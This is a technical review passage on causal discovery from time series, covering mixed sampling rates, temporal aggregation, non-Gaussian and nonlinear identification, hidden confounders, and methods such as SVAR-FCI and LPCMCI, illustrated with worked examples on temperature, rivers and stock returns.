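The loss of accuracy from missing readings depends on the estimation method. Koelbl and Deistler (2018), in *A new approach for estimating VAR systems in the mixed-frequency case*, simulated two series over 500 steps, with every second reading missing from one of them. An estimator based only on covariances with the complete series had 134 times the mean squared error of an ordinary estimator with no readings missing. Their new method reduced this to 24 times, and using its result as the starting point for a search for the most probable parameters reduced it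 to 1.7 times.

All of this requires the fastest series to be recorded at the causal time scale. Tank and colleagues consider one series recorded every two steps and another recorded every six. An analyst might treat the first as complete and the second as having only every third reading. For the system described earlier, in which two lagged routes cancel, this analysis gives a same-time effect and no lagged one, the same false result as before. Tank and colleagues' theorems also cover data in which every series has gaps, if the noise is non-Gaussian. Different sampling rates can even help determine signs that symmetric noise leaves ambiguous, because if one series is recorded every two steps and the other every three, some readings of one come exactly one step before a reading of the other.

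They applied the method to quarterly gross domestic product (GDP) and monthly prices of US Treasury bonds. The best model had a same-time arrow from bond prices to GDP and scored 1,981.1. The model with the reverse arrow scored 1,983.4, and the one with no arrow scored 1,984.0. Such small differences are weak evidence for the direction. The model treats quarterly GDP as a single month's reading, although it is a three-month total.

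### Granger tests with two sampling rates

A researcher can test whether one series Granger-causes another without identifying the whole fine-scale system. In *Testing for Granger Causality with Mixed Frequency Data*, Ghysels, Hill and Motegi (2013) put the three monthly values of one series and the quarterly value of the other into a single list for each quarter, then fit a VAR to these lists. The quarterly series does not Granger-cause the monthly one if its previous value has zero weight in the equations for all three months, and they test whether this holds.

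Keeping the monthly values prevents some false findings. Suppose temperature depends on its previous two values, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and affects sales one step later with a weight of 0.8, while sales affect nothing. If only every second reading of both series is recorded, past sales help to predict temperature because they reflect the skipped temperature before them. In a forecast from the last recorded value of each series, sales get a weight of about 0.08. The working paper's formula gives 0.19 because it ignores the noise in sales. If temperature has no gaps, sales add nothing to the forecast. Ghysels and colleagues prove more generally that if a slow group of series does not Granger-cause a fast group at the fine scale, it does not do so in the mixed data either.

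Mixed data also make real effects of the slow series easier to detect. In one simulation, each series had a persistence of 0.4, and the slow series affected the fast one with a weight of 0.2. A one-unit increase in the slow series then raises the fast one by 0.2 after one month, 0.16 after two and 0.096 after three. Quarterly data capture only the three-month effect, which is the smallest. With 500 quarters, the mixed test detected the effect in 99.7% of samples and the quarterly test in 55.6%. With 100 quarters, a more realistic length, the rates were 38% and 14%.

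The mixed test did worse at detecting effects in the other direction. With 500 quarters of data, it detected an effect of the fast series on the slow one in 41% of samples, compared with 56% for the quarterly test. When both tests skip readings instead of averaging them, the extra monthly values add no information about this effect, but the mixed test has to estimate more weights. Which test is better therefore depends on the direction the researcher cares about.

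### A complete series as an instrument

A complete series can also help measure the effect of one series on another when both of those have gaps. *P-Stationary Structural Equation Modeling* (Reiter, 2026) gives the example of a chain $u \to v \to w$, where the aim is to find the effect of $v$ on $w$. If $v$ and $w$ were complete, a regression would be enough. If both have gaps but $u$ does not, $u$ can serve as an instrument, a variable that affects $v$ and is related to $w$ only through $v$.

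A second sampling rate can reveal the effect of temperature on sales even when temperature has no memory and the records of temperature and sales are independent. Suppose sunshine is recorded at every step, with a variance of 1 and no memory. It raises temperature by 0.5 one step later, and temperature raises sales by 0.8 one step after that. Temperature and sales are recorded only at even steps, so no recorded sale comes one step after a recorded temperature. But the covariance between temperature and the previous step's sunshine is 0.5, and the covariance between sales and the sunshine two steps earlier is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Both can be estimated from the data, and dividing the second by the first gives the effect of temperature on sales, 0.8.

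Real effects may be spread over many lags, so Reiter does this division separately for each frequency of oscillation. The general theorem gives conditions under which a set of instruments identifies an effect despite a given pattern of gaps, sometimes even when every series has gaps. The model is linear, and its weights may vary in a regular cycle, such as the seasons.

Reiter takes the causal graph as known. If sunshine also increases ice cream sales directly, by bringing people outdoors, it is not a valid instrument, and the division gives the wrong answer. Suppose sunshine directly raises sales by a further 0.1 two steps later. The covariance with sales is then 0.5, and the estimated effect of temperature is 1.0 instead of 0.8. In this example, we cannot detect the mistake from the records of the three series, because they would look the same if the effect of temperature really were 1.0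 and the noise in sales were slightly smaller.

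## Recovering causes from sums and averages

Sums are harder to analyse than skipped readings, because neighbouring blocks share some of their noise. In 2017, Gong and colleagues extended their work on skipped readings to sums and averages. Let $\mathbf{X}_T$ be the sum of the two readings in block $T$. Adding up the VAR equations for both steps gives

$$\mathbf{X}_T = A^2\,\mathbf{X}_{T-1} + \mathbf{e}_{2T} + (I+A)\,\mathbf{e}_{2T-1} + A\,\mathbf{e}_{2T-2}$$

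The last shock, $\mathbf{e}_{2T-2}$, occurred in the final step of the previous block, so it is also part of $\mathbf{X}_{T-1}$. Statisticians call such overlapping noise moving-average noise. A block of $k$ steps involves $2k-1$ shocks per variable, compared with $k$ when readings are skipped.

This overlap leads an ordinary VAR to find false feedback, a problem that Tiao and Wei described as early as 1976, according to *The Granularity Paradox* (2026). Going back one more block avoids the problem, because the noise in $\mathbf{X}_T$ shares no shocks with $\mathbf{X}_{T-2}$:

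$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{X}_T, \mathbf{X}_{T-2}) = A^k \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{X}_{T-1}, \mathbf{X}_{T-2})$$

Solving this equation gives $A^k$, but not $A$ itself. The solution also requires the matrix on the right to be invertible. In the temperature and sales example, that matrix is not invertible because past sales do not affect current sales.

### From $A^k$ to $A$

Gong and colleagues again use non-Gaussian noise to get from $A^k$ to $A$. For $k = 2$, the three shocks to each variable enter a record with the weights $I$, $I + A$ and $A$, which can be inferred from the shape of the noise. Under much the same conditions as for skipped readings, the data determine $A$ if the noise is skewed, or if no variable's weight on its own previous value exceeds 1. The second condition fixes the signs even when the noise is symmetric, whereas symmetric noise can leave them undetermined when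 readings are skipped.

Their further claim that $A$ is usually not identifiable with Gaussian noise is too pessimistic. With Gaussian noise and every second reading missing, a persistence of 0.5 looked the same as one of $-0.5$, but neighbouring two-step sums have a correlation of 0.375 in the first case and $-0.125$ in the second. More generally, the covariances determine $A$ if the system is stable and the eigenvalues of $A$ are real, nonzero and different in absolute value. In a system without feedback, the eigenvalues are the variables' weights on their own past. For such systems, non-Gaussian noise makes the estimates more precise but is not needed to identify $A$.

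Gong and colleagues again model the noise as a mixture of Gaussian distributions. There are too many combinations of mixture components to go through, so this time the algorithm draws one plausible combination at random, adjusts $A$ and the noise distributions to fit it, and repeats, giving earlier draws less and less influence. The draws come from a particle filter, which follows many candidate histories and gives more weight to those that fit the records.

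Gong and colleagues tested this on pairs of series, with ten simulated data sets per setting. With 300 records, the mean squared error in $A$ was 0.0001 for two-step blocks and 0.0007 for three-step blocks. A version that assumed Gaussian noise had errors of 0.004 and 0.007 on the same data. Their earlier method for skipped readings had errors of 0.09 and 0.19, whereas guessing zero for every weight would give an error of about 0.08. When the noise was Gaussian, the errors with 300 records were between 0.003 and 0.01. Gong and colleagues attribute these larger errors to a lack of identifiability. But the errors fell in three of four comparisons when the number of records doubled, as one would expect if the covariances determine $A$.

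### Long blocks and self-influence

Longer blocks combine more shocks, which makes the causes harder to recover, so Gong and colleagues recommend a simpler method when $k$ is above about 6. Long averages approximately follow the same-time model $\bar{\mathbf{X}} = A\bar{\mathbf{X}} + \bar{\mathbf{E}}$, so one can apply LiNGAM to them as if they had no time order.

LiNGAM does not allow a variable to affect itself within a record, so its estimate of the effect of variable $i$ on variable $j$ is $A_{ji}/(1 - A_{jj})$, as in the earlier formula for averaged sales. If temperature has an effect of 0.8 on sales, a regression of sales on temperature gives 0.8 when sales keep none of their previous value, but 1.6 when they keep half of it (a persistence of 0.5). Long averages cannot distinguish this second case from an effect of 0.4 with a persistence of 0.75, or an effect of 1.6 with no persistence.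 A zero effect remains zero, so the method can still find the right arrows.

When persistence is strong, dividing by one minus the persistence can make a negligible lagged effect look as large as the real one. For daily temperature and ozone data, the long-block method gave a weight of 0.65 in both directions, although ozone should have little effect on temperature. Gong and colleagues suggest that the blocks were too short for the approximation, but their own short-block estimates indicate that the division could also explain the result. With two steps per day, the lagged weight of temperature in ozone was 0.115 and the reverse weight only 0.022. Dividing each weight by one minus the persistence of the variable it affects (0.84 for ozone and 0.97 for temperature) gives 0.73 and 0.74.

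Gong and colleagues also analysed quarterly American data from 1947 to 1994. Using the long-block method, they found that real money balances (the money supply adjusted for prices) affect inflation with a weight of 0.31, and found no reverse effect. Their short-block estimates, used for comparison, imply a weight of 0.47. This is about 50% larger, although they call the two results close.

Feedback adds another ambiguity because the two-way system with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 fits the same averages as its rearranged equations, which have weights of 2.5 and 2. If the feedback loops do not overlap, Gong and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest product of weights around each loop, which here is 0.2 rather than 5. This choice relies on the system being stable.

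Their simulated test of the long-block method used

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

After division, the correct weights are 0.5 and 2, and the estimates from ten-step blocks were 0.51 and 2.03. However, $A$ has an eigenvalue of 1, which violates the paper's own stability condition. Both series wander while staying close to the line $y = 2x$. Since $x = 0.5y$ is the same line, a method that finds this line gets both weights right without any information about causal direction.

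### Averaging removes the evidence of direction

LiNGAM requires non-Gaussian noise, but averaging makes noise more Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent shocks is nearly Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each shock.

Excess kurtosis, one measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian, is zero for a Gaussian distribution and $-1.2$ for a uniform one. Adding up $k$ independent shocks divides it by $k$, so 144 uniform shocks give a daily total with an excess kurtosis of about $-0.008$. To distinguish that from zero, a researcher would need about 1.4 million daily totals, or nearly 3,800 years of data.

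Fan and colleagues measured how quickly the evidence for causal direction disappears as blocks get longer. In their simulation, $y$ was twice $x$ plus noise, all the randomness was uniform, and each data set had 10,000 records. A version of LiNGAM found the right direction almost every time for very short blocks, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, as the block length $k$ rose from 3 to 30.

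In another experiment, they compared a linear system with lagged effects to the same system with immediate effects. A standard search method treated the two alike once blocks were about 20 steps long. Blocks long enough for the same-time model to be accurate may therefore be too long for LiNGAM to find a causal direction.

### Whether a nonlinear effect survives

Nonlinear effects can reveal causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian. In an additive-noise model, the effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise, $y = f(x) + e$. If $f$ is curved, a model of this form usually exists in only one direction.

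Fan and colleagues ask whether such a model still holds after summation, a property they call functional consistency. They first shift each series so that effects occur in the same step as their causes, which changes only a few readings at the edges of a long block. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the sums over a block. Functional consistency requires a function $\hat f$ such that $Y = \hat f(X) + N$, with $N$ independent of $X$, and no such function in the reverse direction. They prove that, apart from a constant, the only candidate is the average total effect for a given sum:

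$$\hat f(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) \,\Big|\, X = T\Big]$$

The model exists in the causal direction if and only if the remainder, the part this function leaves unexplained, is independent of $X$. In particular, the remainder's variance must be the same for every $T$.

Electricity use is a natural example, because people use more of it in both cold and hot weather. Suppose use depends on $x^2$, where $x$ is the departure from a comfortable temperature, and take two independent standard Gaussian readings with sum $T$ and difference $D$. For Gaussian readings, the sum and the difference are independent. Then

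$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \frac{T^2}{2} + \frac{D^2}{2}$$

The best prediction from $T$ is $T^2/2 + 1$, and the remainder has a variance of 2 whatever $T$ is. An additive-noise model therefore still holds, with a flatter curve. It also holds for longer blocks of $k$ readings, but $T$ then explains only $1/k$ of the variation in the sum of squares. With 144 readings that is less than 1%, so the causal direction would be hard to find.

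If the effect depends on $x^3$ instead,

$$x_1^3 + x_2^3 = \frac{T^3}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\,T D^2$$

The prediction is now $T^3/4 + 1.5T$, and the variance of the remainder is $4.5T^2$. When $T$ is near zero, the two cubes nearly cancel and the prediction is almost exact. When $T$ is large, the total depends heavily on how the warmth was divided between the readings. The remainder depends on $T$, so no additive-noise model exists in the causal direction.

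The squared relationship still holds after summing only because the readings are Gaussian. In Fan and colleagues' test of a squared effect, $x$ was instead uniform between 0 and 1. Two such readings that add up to nearly 0 or nearly 2 must be almost equal, whereas two that add up to 1 can be far apart, so the variance of the remainder again depends on the sum. As blocks get longer, the sums of $x$ and $x^2$ also become closer to jointly Gaussian, so their relationship becomes closer to linear and models in both directions fit. In the experiment, the additive-noise method lost accuracy even faster than LiNGAM.

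Aggregation can also make one mechanism look different in different places. In the cubic example, the coefficient of $T$ is 1.5 if the readings have a standard deviation of 1, but 6 if it is 2. Two regions with the same causal mechanism but different climates would therefore have different curves for their totals. (Fan and colleagues' formula for this example leaves out the cubic term and halves the linear one, but their conclusion is still correct.)

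Biologists face a similar problem when they measure gene activity summed over many cells. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (Luo, Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the noise in the total to be the sum of the original noise terms. Only linear effects meet this requirement. The squared effect fails because $D^2/2$ becomes part of the noise. The definition is unnecessarily strict for finding only the direction, but it suits someone who wants the noise to represent the same unmeasured causes as before summing. In the paper's simulations, averaging reduced the precision of the additive-noise method from 96% to 45% for nonlinear effects and from 100% to 83% for linear ones. In the eight real gene data sets it examined, most relations between genes were far from linear.

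### Which independencies survive

Search methods such as the PC algorithm can work without an additive-noise model, but only if the sums have the same conditional independencies as the summary graph. Fan and colleagues call this requirement conditional independence consistency.

Suppose very cold and very hot weather increase both electricity use and hospital admissions, and neither affects the other. At any given temperature, electricity use and admissions are independent. But of two days with the same average temperature, the one with larger temperature swings will have more of both. If there are two Gaussian temperature readings per day, and electricity use and admissions at each reading equal the squared temperature plus separate noise of variance 1, their daily totals have a correlation of 0.5 given the average temperature. A search method would wrongly link electricity use to hospital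 admissions.

The same thing can happen in a chain, because the total of the middle variable does not fix its individual values. For a chain or a common cause with middle variable $y$, Fan and colleagues prove that the totals $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$ if and only if, for all values of the totals,

$$\int p(Z \mid y_1,\dots,y_k)\,\big[\,p(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid Y, X) - p(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid Y)\,\big]\,dy_1\cdots dy_k = 0$$

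The difference in brackets represents the information $X$ adds about the individual readings of $y$ once their total is known. The first factor describes how $Z$ depends on those readings. The integral is zero if $X$ adds no information beyond the total, or if $Z$ depends on the readings only through their total.

One linear effect can be enough to preserve a conditional independence when data are summed or averaged. If temperature affects ice cream sales linearly, the day's sales are 0.8 times the total of the temperature readings, plus noise, however the warmth was spread over the day. Sales are then independent of electricity use given average temperature, even though electricity use responds nonlinearly to temperature. Likewise, in the chain from heat to visitors to sales, if visitors affect sales linearly, heat and sales remain independent given the day's total visitors.

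A linear effect of heat on visitors is less reliable. Fan and colleagues show that it is enough if both series are stationary and Gaussian, but their proof covers only two-step blocks. They say the proof extends easily to longer blocks, which is wrong if heat has memory. With three steps and a persistence of 0.5, the middle reading of visitors is more closely related to total heat than the first or last reading, so total visitors leave out some of the information about heat. The problem arises near the edges of the block, so it matters less in long blocks.

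If $x$ and $z$ are independent causes of a common effect $y$, every reading of $x$ is independent of every reading of $z$, so their totals are independent too. These totals generally become dependent given the total of $y$.

Fan and colleagues checked these results with two-step blocks and 1,000 records per data set. The nonlinear effects combined squares, cubes and an S-shaped function. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level rejected an independence that should hold.

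| Effects | Chain: $X$ and $Z$ given $Y$ | Common cause: $X$ and $Z$ given $Y$ | Common effect: $X$ and $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Only the link between $x$ and $y$ nonlinear | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Only the link between $y$ and $z$ nonlinear | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Both nonlinear | 18% | 58% | 6% |

With one linear effect, the error rate stayed close to 5%. When $Y$ is a common effect of $X$ and $Z$, the test should also detect that $X$ and $Z$ are dependent given $Y$. It detected this dependence in 99% of samples when both effects were linear but in only 29% when both were nonlinear.

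To see how this affects whole graphs, Fan and colleagues simulated four variables, in which two independent causes affected a third variable and the third affected the fourth. They applied the PC algorithm; FCI, a related method that allows for latent common causes; and GES, which looks for the graph with the best score. When all effects were linear, summing pairs of readings did not make the methods less accurate. With squared effects, all three methods were right about 90% of the time on the original data and much less often on the sums. GES was the most accurate on the sums, at around 70%, but when they increased the variance of one noise term from 1 to 4, its accuracy fell to 13% or 28%, depending on which term they changed.

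When the PC algorithm was also given the correct links without directions, it recovered the correct Markov equivalence class every time, because it could still identify common effects from the sums. This helps only if a researcher already knows which variables are directly linked, and false links are the main problem with nonlinear sums.

### Daily stock returns

The log return of a stock is the change in the logarithm of its price, so a daily return is exactly the sum of that day's one-minute returns. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance*, use this fact to justify applying same-time methods to daily and hourly returns of large American companies. The approximation for long blocks should work well here, because a full American trading day has 390 minutes and *Are the contemporary financial fluctuations sooner converging to normal?* reports that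 the correlation between successive returns disappears after about 20 minutes.

The direction of effects is more doubtful. Dong and colleagues use non-Gaussian noise to infer the direction of links, although they later assume Gaussian noise to estimate the weights. Returns are well known to look more Gaussian over longer periods, a tendency that *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) calls aggregational Gaussianity. In *Stylized facts of the Indian Stock Market* (2019), tests rejected a Gaussian distribution for fewer stocks as the period grew from a day to a quarter, though part of that decline may be because there were fewer quarterly records.

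As the period lengthens, real stock returns become Gaussian much more slowly than sums of independent shocks do. *Scaling of the distribution of price fluctuations of individual companies* found that returns over periods from five minutes to 16 days had the same heavy-tailed shape. *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices* found that 16-day returns of the S&P 500 index were not close to Gaussian, whereas sums of 256 independent simulated values with heavy tails were indistinguishable from Gaussian. This is probably because volatility, the typical size of price changes, stays high or low for months, so the shocks within a period are not independent.

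This remaining non-Gaussianity is not necessarily enough to identify the direction of causation. Suppose the noise in two stocks' returns is Gaussian each day, but its variance rises and falls together for both stocks as the market alternates between calm and turbulent days. Over many days, each stock's returns have heavy tails. But the models $x \to y$ and $y \to x$ fit equally well every day, each with the same weights throughout, so no number of days is enough to distinguish them. The direction can be identified if each stock's volatility varies separately, which is only partly true of real markets.

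Dong and colleagues assume that effects between stocks are linear, and they judge their graphs by whether the results seem reasonable. They found an arrow from Pfizer to Boeing in the daily returns of ten stocks from 2019 to 2023, which they explain by the effect of vaccines on confidence in travel. They had no straightforward explanation for an arrow from Walmart to Apple. A plausible explanation is weak evidence for an arrow's direction, since people can often think of one for the opposite direction.

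There is also some evidence that effects between national markets are not linear. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* examined 26 financial markets and found that European trading affected a later market during crises, mainly through the largest tenth of European price movements. Besides using daily totals, the study split the later market's day at its opening price, which traders set after the European session had ended. During crises, the European session helped to predict trading later in the day, which it would not have done if the opening price had already reflected all the European news.

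## Telling a missing common cause from a same-time effect

Two stocks can rise on the same day because one affects the other or because investors in both react to the same news. Granger named missing variables, along with slow recording, as a source of apparent instantaneous causality, and a single missing variable is enough to produce it.

Suppose that rain, $h$, swells two rivers in separate valleys one day later:

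$$x_t = h_{t-1} + e_{1,t}, \qquad y_t = h_{t-1} + e_{2,t}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the flows of the first and second rivers. The rain and the two noise terms each have variance 1 and are independent of each other and from day to day. Each flow therefore has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. Earlier flows don't help predict later ones, and without rainfall records the whole connection seems to arise within the day. Regressing $y$ on $x$ gives a slope of 0.5. Read as a causal effect, this would mean that adding one unit of water to the first river raises the second river's flow by 0.5, but the added water would not change the second river's flow.

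If the rain takes a day longer to reach the second river, the same-day correlation disappears. $y_t$ now has a covariance of 1 with $x_{t-1}$, so a VAR for $y_t$ has a coefficient of 0.5 on the first river's flow on the previous day. This reduces the error variance for $y_t$ from 2 to 1.5, so $x$ Granger-causes $y$ even though it doesn't affect it.

If the rain is autocorrelated, the rivers can appear to show both feedback and instantaneous causality, although neither affects the other. Suppose each day's rain is 0.8 times the previous day's plus independent noise, with the same total variance of 1, and again reaches both rivers after one day. Each river's past flows then help forecast the other, because they contain information about the rain. In the best forecast of $y_t$, the last three values of $x$ have weights of about 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03, and past values of $y$ have the same weights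 in the forecast of $x_t$. The forecast errors still have a correlation of 0.34, which looks like instantaneous causality.

### Measurement error as a missing variable

Measurement error can have similar effects. Unrecorded error is a kind of missing variable, because an analyst could include the error in the model if someone had recorded it for each reading. *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2018) uses this idea to work out when such errors create false Granger causality.

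In the original temperature and sales example, suppose the thermometer adds an independent error with a variance of 1 to every reading. A VAR(1) fitted to unlimited data then gives the previous temperature a weight of 0.43 in the sales equation instead of 0.8. It also gives previous sales a weight of 0.07 in the temperature equation instead of zero, because sales contain information about earlier warmth that the thermometer recorded only roughly. The VAR's noise terms have a correlation of 0.13 because whatever the thermometer missed about the previous temperature affects both present values.

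Errors in the sales figures alone would not make sales seem to predict the weather. The 2018 paper proves that errors in the supposed cause cannot create false Granger causality if the supposed effect is free of error. Errors in the supposed effect, however, almost always create it if the two series are related and the supposed effect has some memory. This corrects a 2007 argument by Solo that independent errors do not create false causality. Small errors matter little, because the false weights shrink in proportion to the error variance and the false improvement in the forecast shrinks with the square of that variance. With an error variance of 0.1, the weight of previous sales in predicting temperature is 0.01.

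### What two Gaussian series leave open

A same-time effect in either direction or a hidden common cause can explain two Gaussian series without memory equally well, as with the two noise terms in the first section. Memory adds evidence, but telling these explanations apart still requires a further assumption.

In the earlier example, warmth affects sales within the step with a weight of 0.5. The VAR for that system gives the previous temperature a weight of 0.25 in sales, and its noise terms have a correlation of 0.5. With suitable variances, a system with no same-time effect of temperature on sales can have the same VAR. In this second system, the previous temperature directly affects sales with a weight of 0.25, and a hidden variable without memory, such as a street festival that draws crowds and heats the square, affects both temperature and sales. Raising the present temperature by one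 unit raises present sales by 0.5 in the first system and not at all in the second, but no amount of data from the two series can show which system is correct.

The hidden-cause explanation requires a coincidence, since its lagged weight must equal the product of temperature's persistence and the noise correlation, $0.5 \times 0.5$. If the VAR instead gave the previous temperature no weight in sales, the same-time arrow would require a coincidence, a direct lagged effect of $-0.25$ that exactly cancels the indirect one. The faithfulness assumption rules out both coincidences. It is reasonable when nothing would make the weights match, but it could be wrong, and a few hundred records are too few to distinguish a near-match from an exact one.

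### Edges with undecided ends

Methods that allow for hidden causes usually draw only the observed variables and use the ends of each edge to show what the data imply. Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, explain the marks:

- An arrowhead at $y$ means that $y$ is not a cause of $x$, even indirectly.
- A plain end, or tail, at $x$ means that $x$ is a cause of $y$, directly or indirectly.
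- A circle means that the data are compatible with either an arrowhead or a tail.

The edge $x \leftrightarrow y$ means that neither variable causes the other, so they must share a hidden common cause. An edge with a circle at $x$ and an arrowhead at $y$ could represent either a hidden common cause or an effect of $x$ on $y$. The edge $x \to y$ means that $x$ affects $y$, but they may have a hidden common cause as well, so a regression may still estimate the effect incorrectly.

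Even if the hidden part of a system is a large network, these graphs don't need to represent it. *Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity* (Chicharro and Panzeri, 2014) describes Verma's proof that any such network implies the same independencies among the observed variables as a simpler one. In the simpler network, the hidden variables are not linked to one another, and each affects exactly two observed variables.

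The past of each series determines the marks on the edge between their present values. Suppose both rivers have some memory and share only a hidden cause without memory. Yesterday's flow in the first river is then independent of today's flow in the second, given yesterday's flow in the second. The two become dependent once today's flow in the first river is also known, so that flow is a collider and gets an arrowhead. The same argument with the rivers exchanged puts an arrowhead at the other end. If the first river instead feeds the second within the day, yesterday's flow in the first is related to today's flow in the second but becomes independent of it given today's flow in the first, which therefore gets a tail. PCMCI+ uses the same evidence but assumes that there are no hidden causes, so it would treat two arrowheads on one edge as a contradiction.

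### SVAR-FCI and LPCMCI

The standard method for drawing such graphs is FCI (Fast Causal Inference), which was not designed for time series. Its first adaptation to time series, in 2010, excluded same-time effects, according to *From Temporal to Contemporaneous Iterative Causal Discovery* (Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues, 2023). Malinsky and Spirtes allowed both same-time effects and arbitrary hidden processes in *Causal Structure Learning from Multivariate Time Series in Settings with Unmeasured Confounding* (2018). Their method is called SVAR-FCI, after the structural VAR.

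SVAR-FCI starts with an edge between every pair of readings within a chosen maximum lag. It removes an edge if the pair is independent given some set of other readings, trying small sets first. It then marks the colliders, uses them to find further sets worth testing, and removes more edges. After that, it clears the marks and applies a fixed list of rules to mark the remaining edges. Time order rules out any effect of a later reading on an earlier one. Because causal relations do not change over time, removing one edge also removes its copies at all other times. The direction of a same-time edge can come only from the independence tests.

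The method requires faithfulness, no cycles of same-time effects, and no selection of records based on the variables' values. It makes no assumption about the form of the effects or the distribution of the noise, although the independence tests may. The later paper *Learning the Structure of a Nonstationary Vector Autoregression*, by Malinsky and Spirtes, extends a related method to nonstationary series.

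Strong persistence makes SVAR-FCI miss many true links, as it does the PC algorithm. Suppose a hidden cause gives the noise in two series a correlation of 0.5, and the first series keeps 0.95 of its previous value while the second keeps nothing. The recorded values have a correlation of only 0.16, because most of the variation in the first series comes from its own past. Conditioning on the first series' previous value brings the correlation back to 0.5, but SVAR-FCI may already have removed the edge after testing the weaker correlation.

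Gerhardus and Runge's method, LPCMCI, makes the same assumptions but includes the known direct causes of both variables in every test and excludes variables already found not to cause either. This requires finding some causes before the search is over, so LPCMCI marks edges while it is still removing them. After each preliminary round, it restores all the edges but keeps the causes it has found and uses them from the start of the next round. A final round also tests pairs in which neither variable causes the other. Gerhardus and Runge prove that, with error-free tests, LPCMCI finds everything that the independencies, time order and unchanging relations determine.

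The methods were tested on simulated series of 500 time points, with 500 data sets per setting. About 30% of the variables were hidden, and 30% of the links between variables were same-time. Without persistence, LPCMCI and SVAR-FCI did equally well. With strong persistence and four preliminary rounds, LPCMCI recovered a larger share of the correct marks on same-time edges than SVAR-FCI, by more than 0.4, though a slightly smaller share of the marks it drew there were right. The improvement for lagged edges was about 0.1. With discrete variables, however, extra preliminary rounds made LPCMCI worse.

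The choice of maximum lag also matters more when there are hidden variables. Readings from before the chosen window act as hidden causes too, so a longer window can remove edges between recent readings even if every test is correct. *Characterization of causal ancestral graphs for time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus, 2024) describes a narrower class of graphs that uses the time structure more fully and so allows stronger causal conclusions without further assumptions.

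Gerhardus and Runge also tested LPCMCI on three years of average daily river flows in the upper Danube basin. Water in the Iller takes about a day to reach the measuring station on the Danube, so they expected a same-day arrow from the Iller to the Danube. The Isar joins the Danube below that station, so it should be connected to the other two only through the weather. LPCMCI found the arrow from the Iller to the Danube with one to four preliminary rounds, and it always found a bidirected edge between the Iller and the Isar. But with three or four rounds, it also drew a false arrow from the Isar to the Danube. SVAR-FCI found edges between the Iller and each of the other two rivers but gave them no direction at any of the usual significance levels.

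These results are encouraging because LPCMCI distinguished an effect from the influence of shared weather in the same small data set. But the settings that did best in simulations produced the false arrow. Gerhardus and Runge point out that heavy rain probably violates the assumption that the process doesn't change over time.

### Evidence beyond two Gaussian series

The most direct remedy is to measure the common cause. The flows in the first example are independent given the previous day's rain. But adjusting for readings from a rain gauge with an error variance of 1 would lower their correlation only from 0.5 to 0.33, so a correlation that remains after adjustment does not prove a same-time effect.

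An instrument can help even if nobody measures the rain. For example, water released from a reservoir into the first river is correlated with the second river's flow only if the first river affects the second. Dividing one covariance by another then gives the size of the effect, as in the earlier sunshine example. This works however strongly rain affects both rivers, provided that the operators do not use the weather forecast to decide when to release water. The previous value of $x$ plays a similar role in the graphs above, assuming it has no direct effect on $y$.

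Non-Gaussian noise provides a different kind of evidence. Ni (2026) notes in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that hidden causes and measurement error add further components to the observed mixtures. Suppose most shocks are tiny and a few are large. In the first example, a plot of $y$ against $x$ then has outliers along a horizontal line from shocks to the first river alone, a vertical line from shocks to the second alone, and a diagonal line from heavy rain. If the first river instead affects the second within the step with a weight of 0.5, and there is no hidden cause, shocks to the first river lie along a line with a slope of 0.5 and there are no outliers along the horizontal line. A day when the first river floods but the second does not respond is therefore evidence against a same-time effect.

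A skipped reading can produce the same three lines as a hidden variable, as in the subsampled temperature and sales example. With both a hidden cause and a same-time effect, two of the lines slope. For example, if rain directly adds one unit to each river and the first river affects the second with a weight of 0.5, the slopes are 1.5 for rain and 0.5 for the first river's own shocks. The plot doesn't show which line belongs to which source, so the effect could be either 0.5 or 1.5. For the same reason, outliers along the horizontal line could in principle come from a hidden cause whose direct and indirect effects on $y$ cancel, and only the faithfulness assumption rules this out.

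An intervention avoids these ambiguities. If the operators release water on randomly chosen days, rain cannot explain a difference in the second river between those days and others. The review *Causal Structure Learning* describes an algorithm, $\Psi$-FCI, that combines such experiments with ordinary observations when there are hidden causes, even if we don't know which variables the interventions changed. However, an experiment with daily records can only separate an effect from a common cause, not an immediate effect from one that takes an hour.

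### Warning signs and corrections

A researcher without extra variables or experiments can still look for signs that something is missing. In the example of persistent rain, the weights of past flows shrink but never reach zero, so including more history keeps changing the forecast. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (Adedayo, 2026) turns this into a test. The test runs a search method several times, each time conditioning on one more past step but reporting only effects at a lag of one, and measures how many arrows appear or disappear.

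Adedayo simulated ten variables over 2,000 time points, with ten repeats per condition. When each variable depended only on the previous step and nothing was hidden, the graph stayed the same at every depth from one to seven. With a hidden driver that kept 0.8 of its previous value, the graph changed in all ten repeats for one search method and in eight for another. Adedayo planned to test systems with omitted longer lags but excluded them because some simulations grew without limit.

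In recordings of 25 neurons from each of four zebrafish larvae, conditioning on a second past step removed 8% to 27% of the arrows in the inferred graphs. But graphs from surrogate data, simulated from a fitted model without hidden memory, changed by similar or larger amounts. The test therefore gave no significant evidence of a hidden driver, although the fitted model described the recordings imperfectly.

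The diagnostic does not identify what is missing, since omitted lags or measurement error could also make the graph unstable. It also can't detect the simplest case in this section, where rain that is independent from day to day gives two rivers a same-day correlation of 0.5. The rivers' past adds no information, so the graph is the same at every depth.

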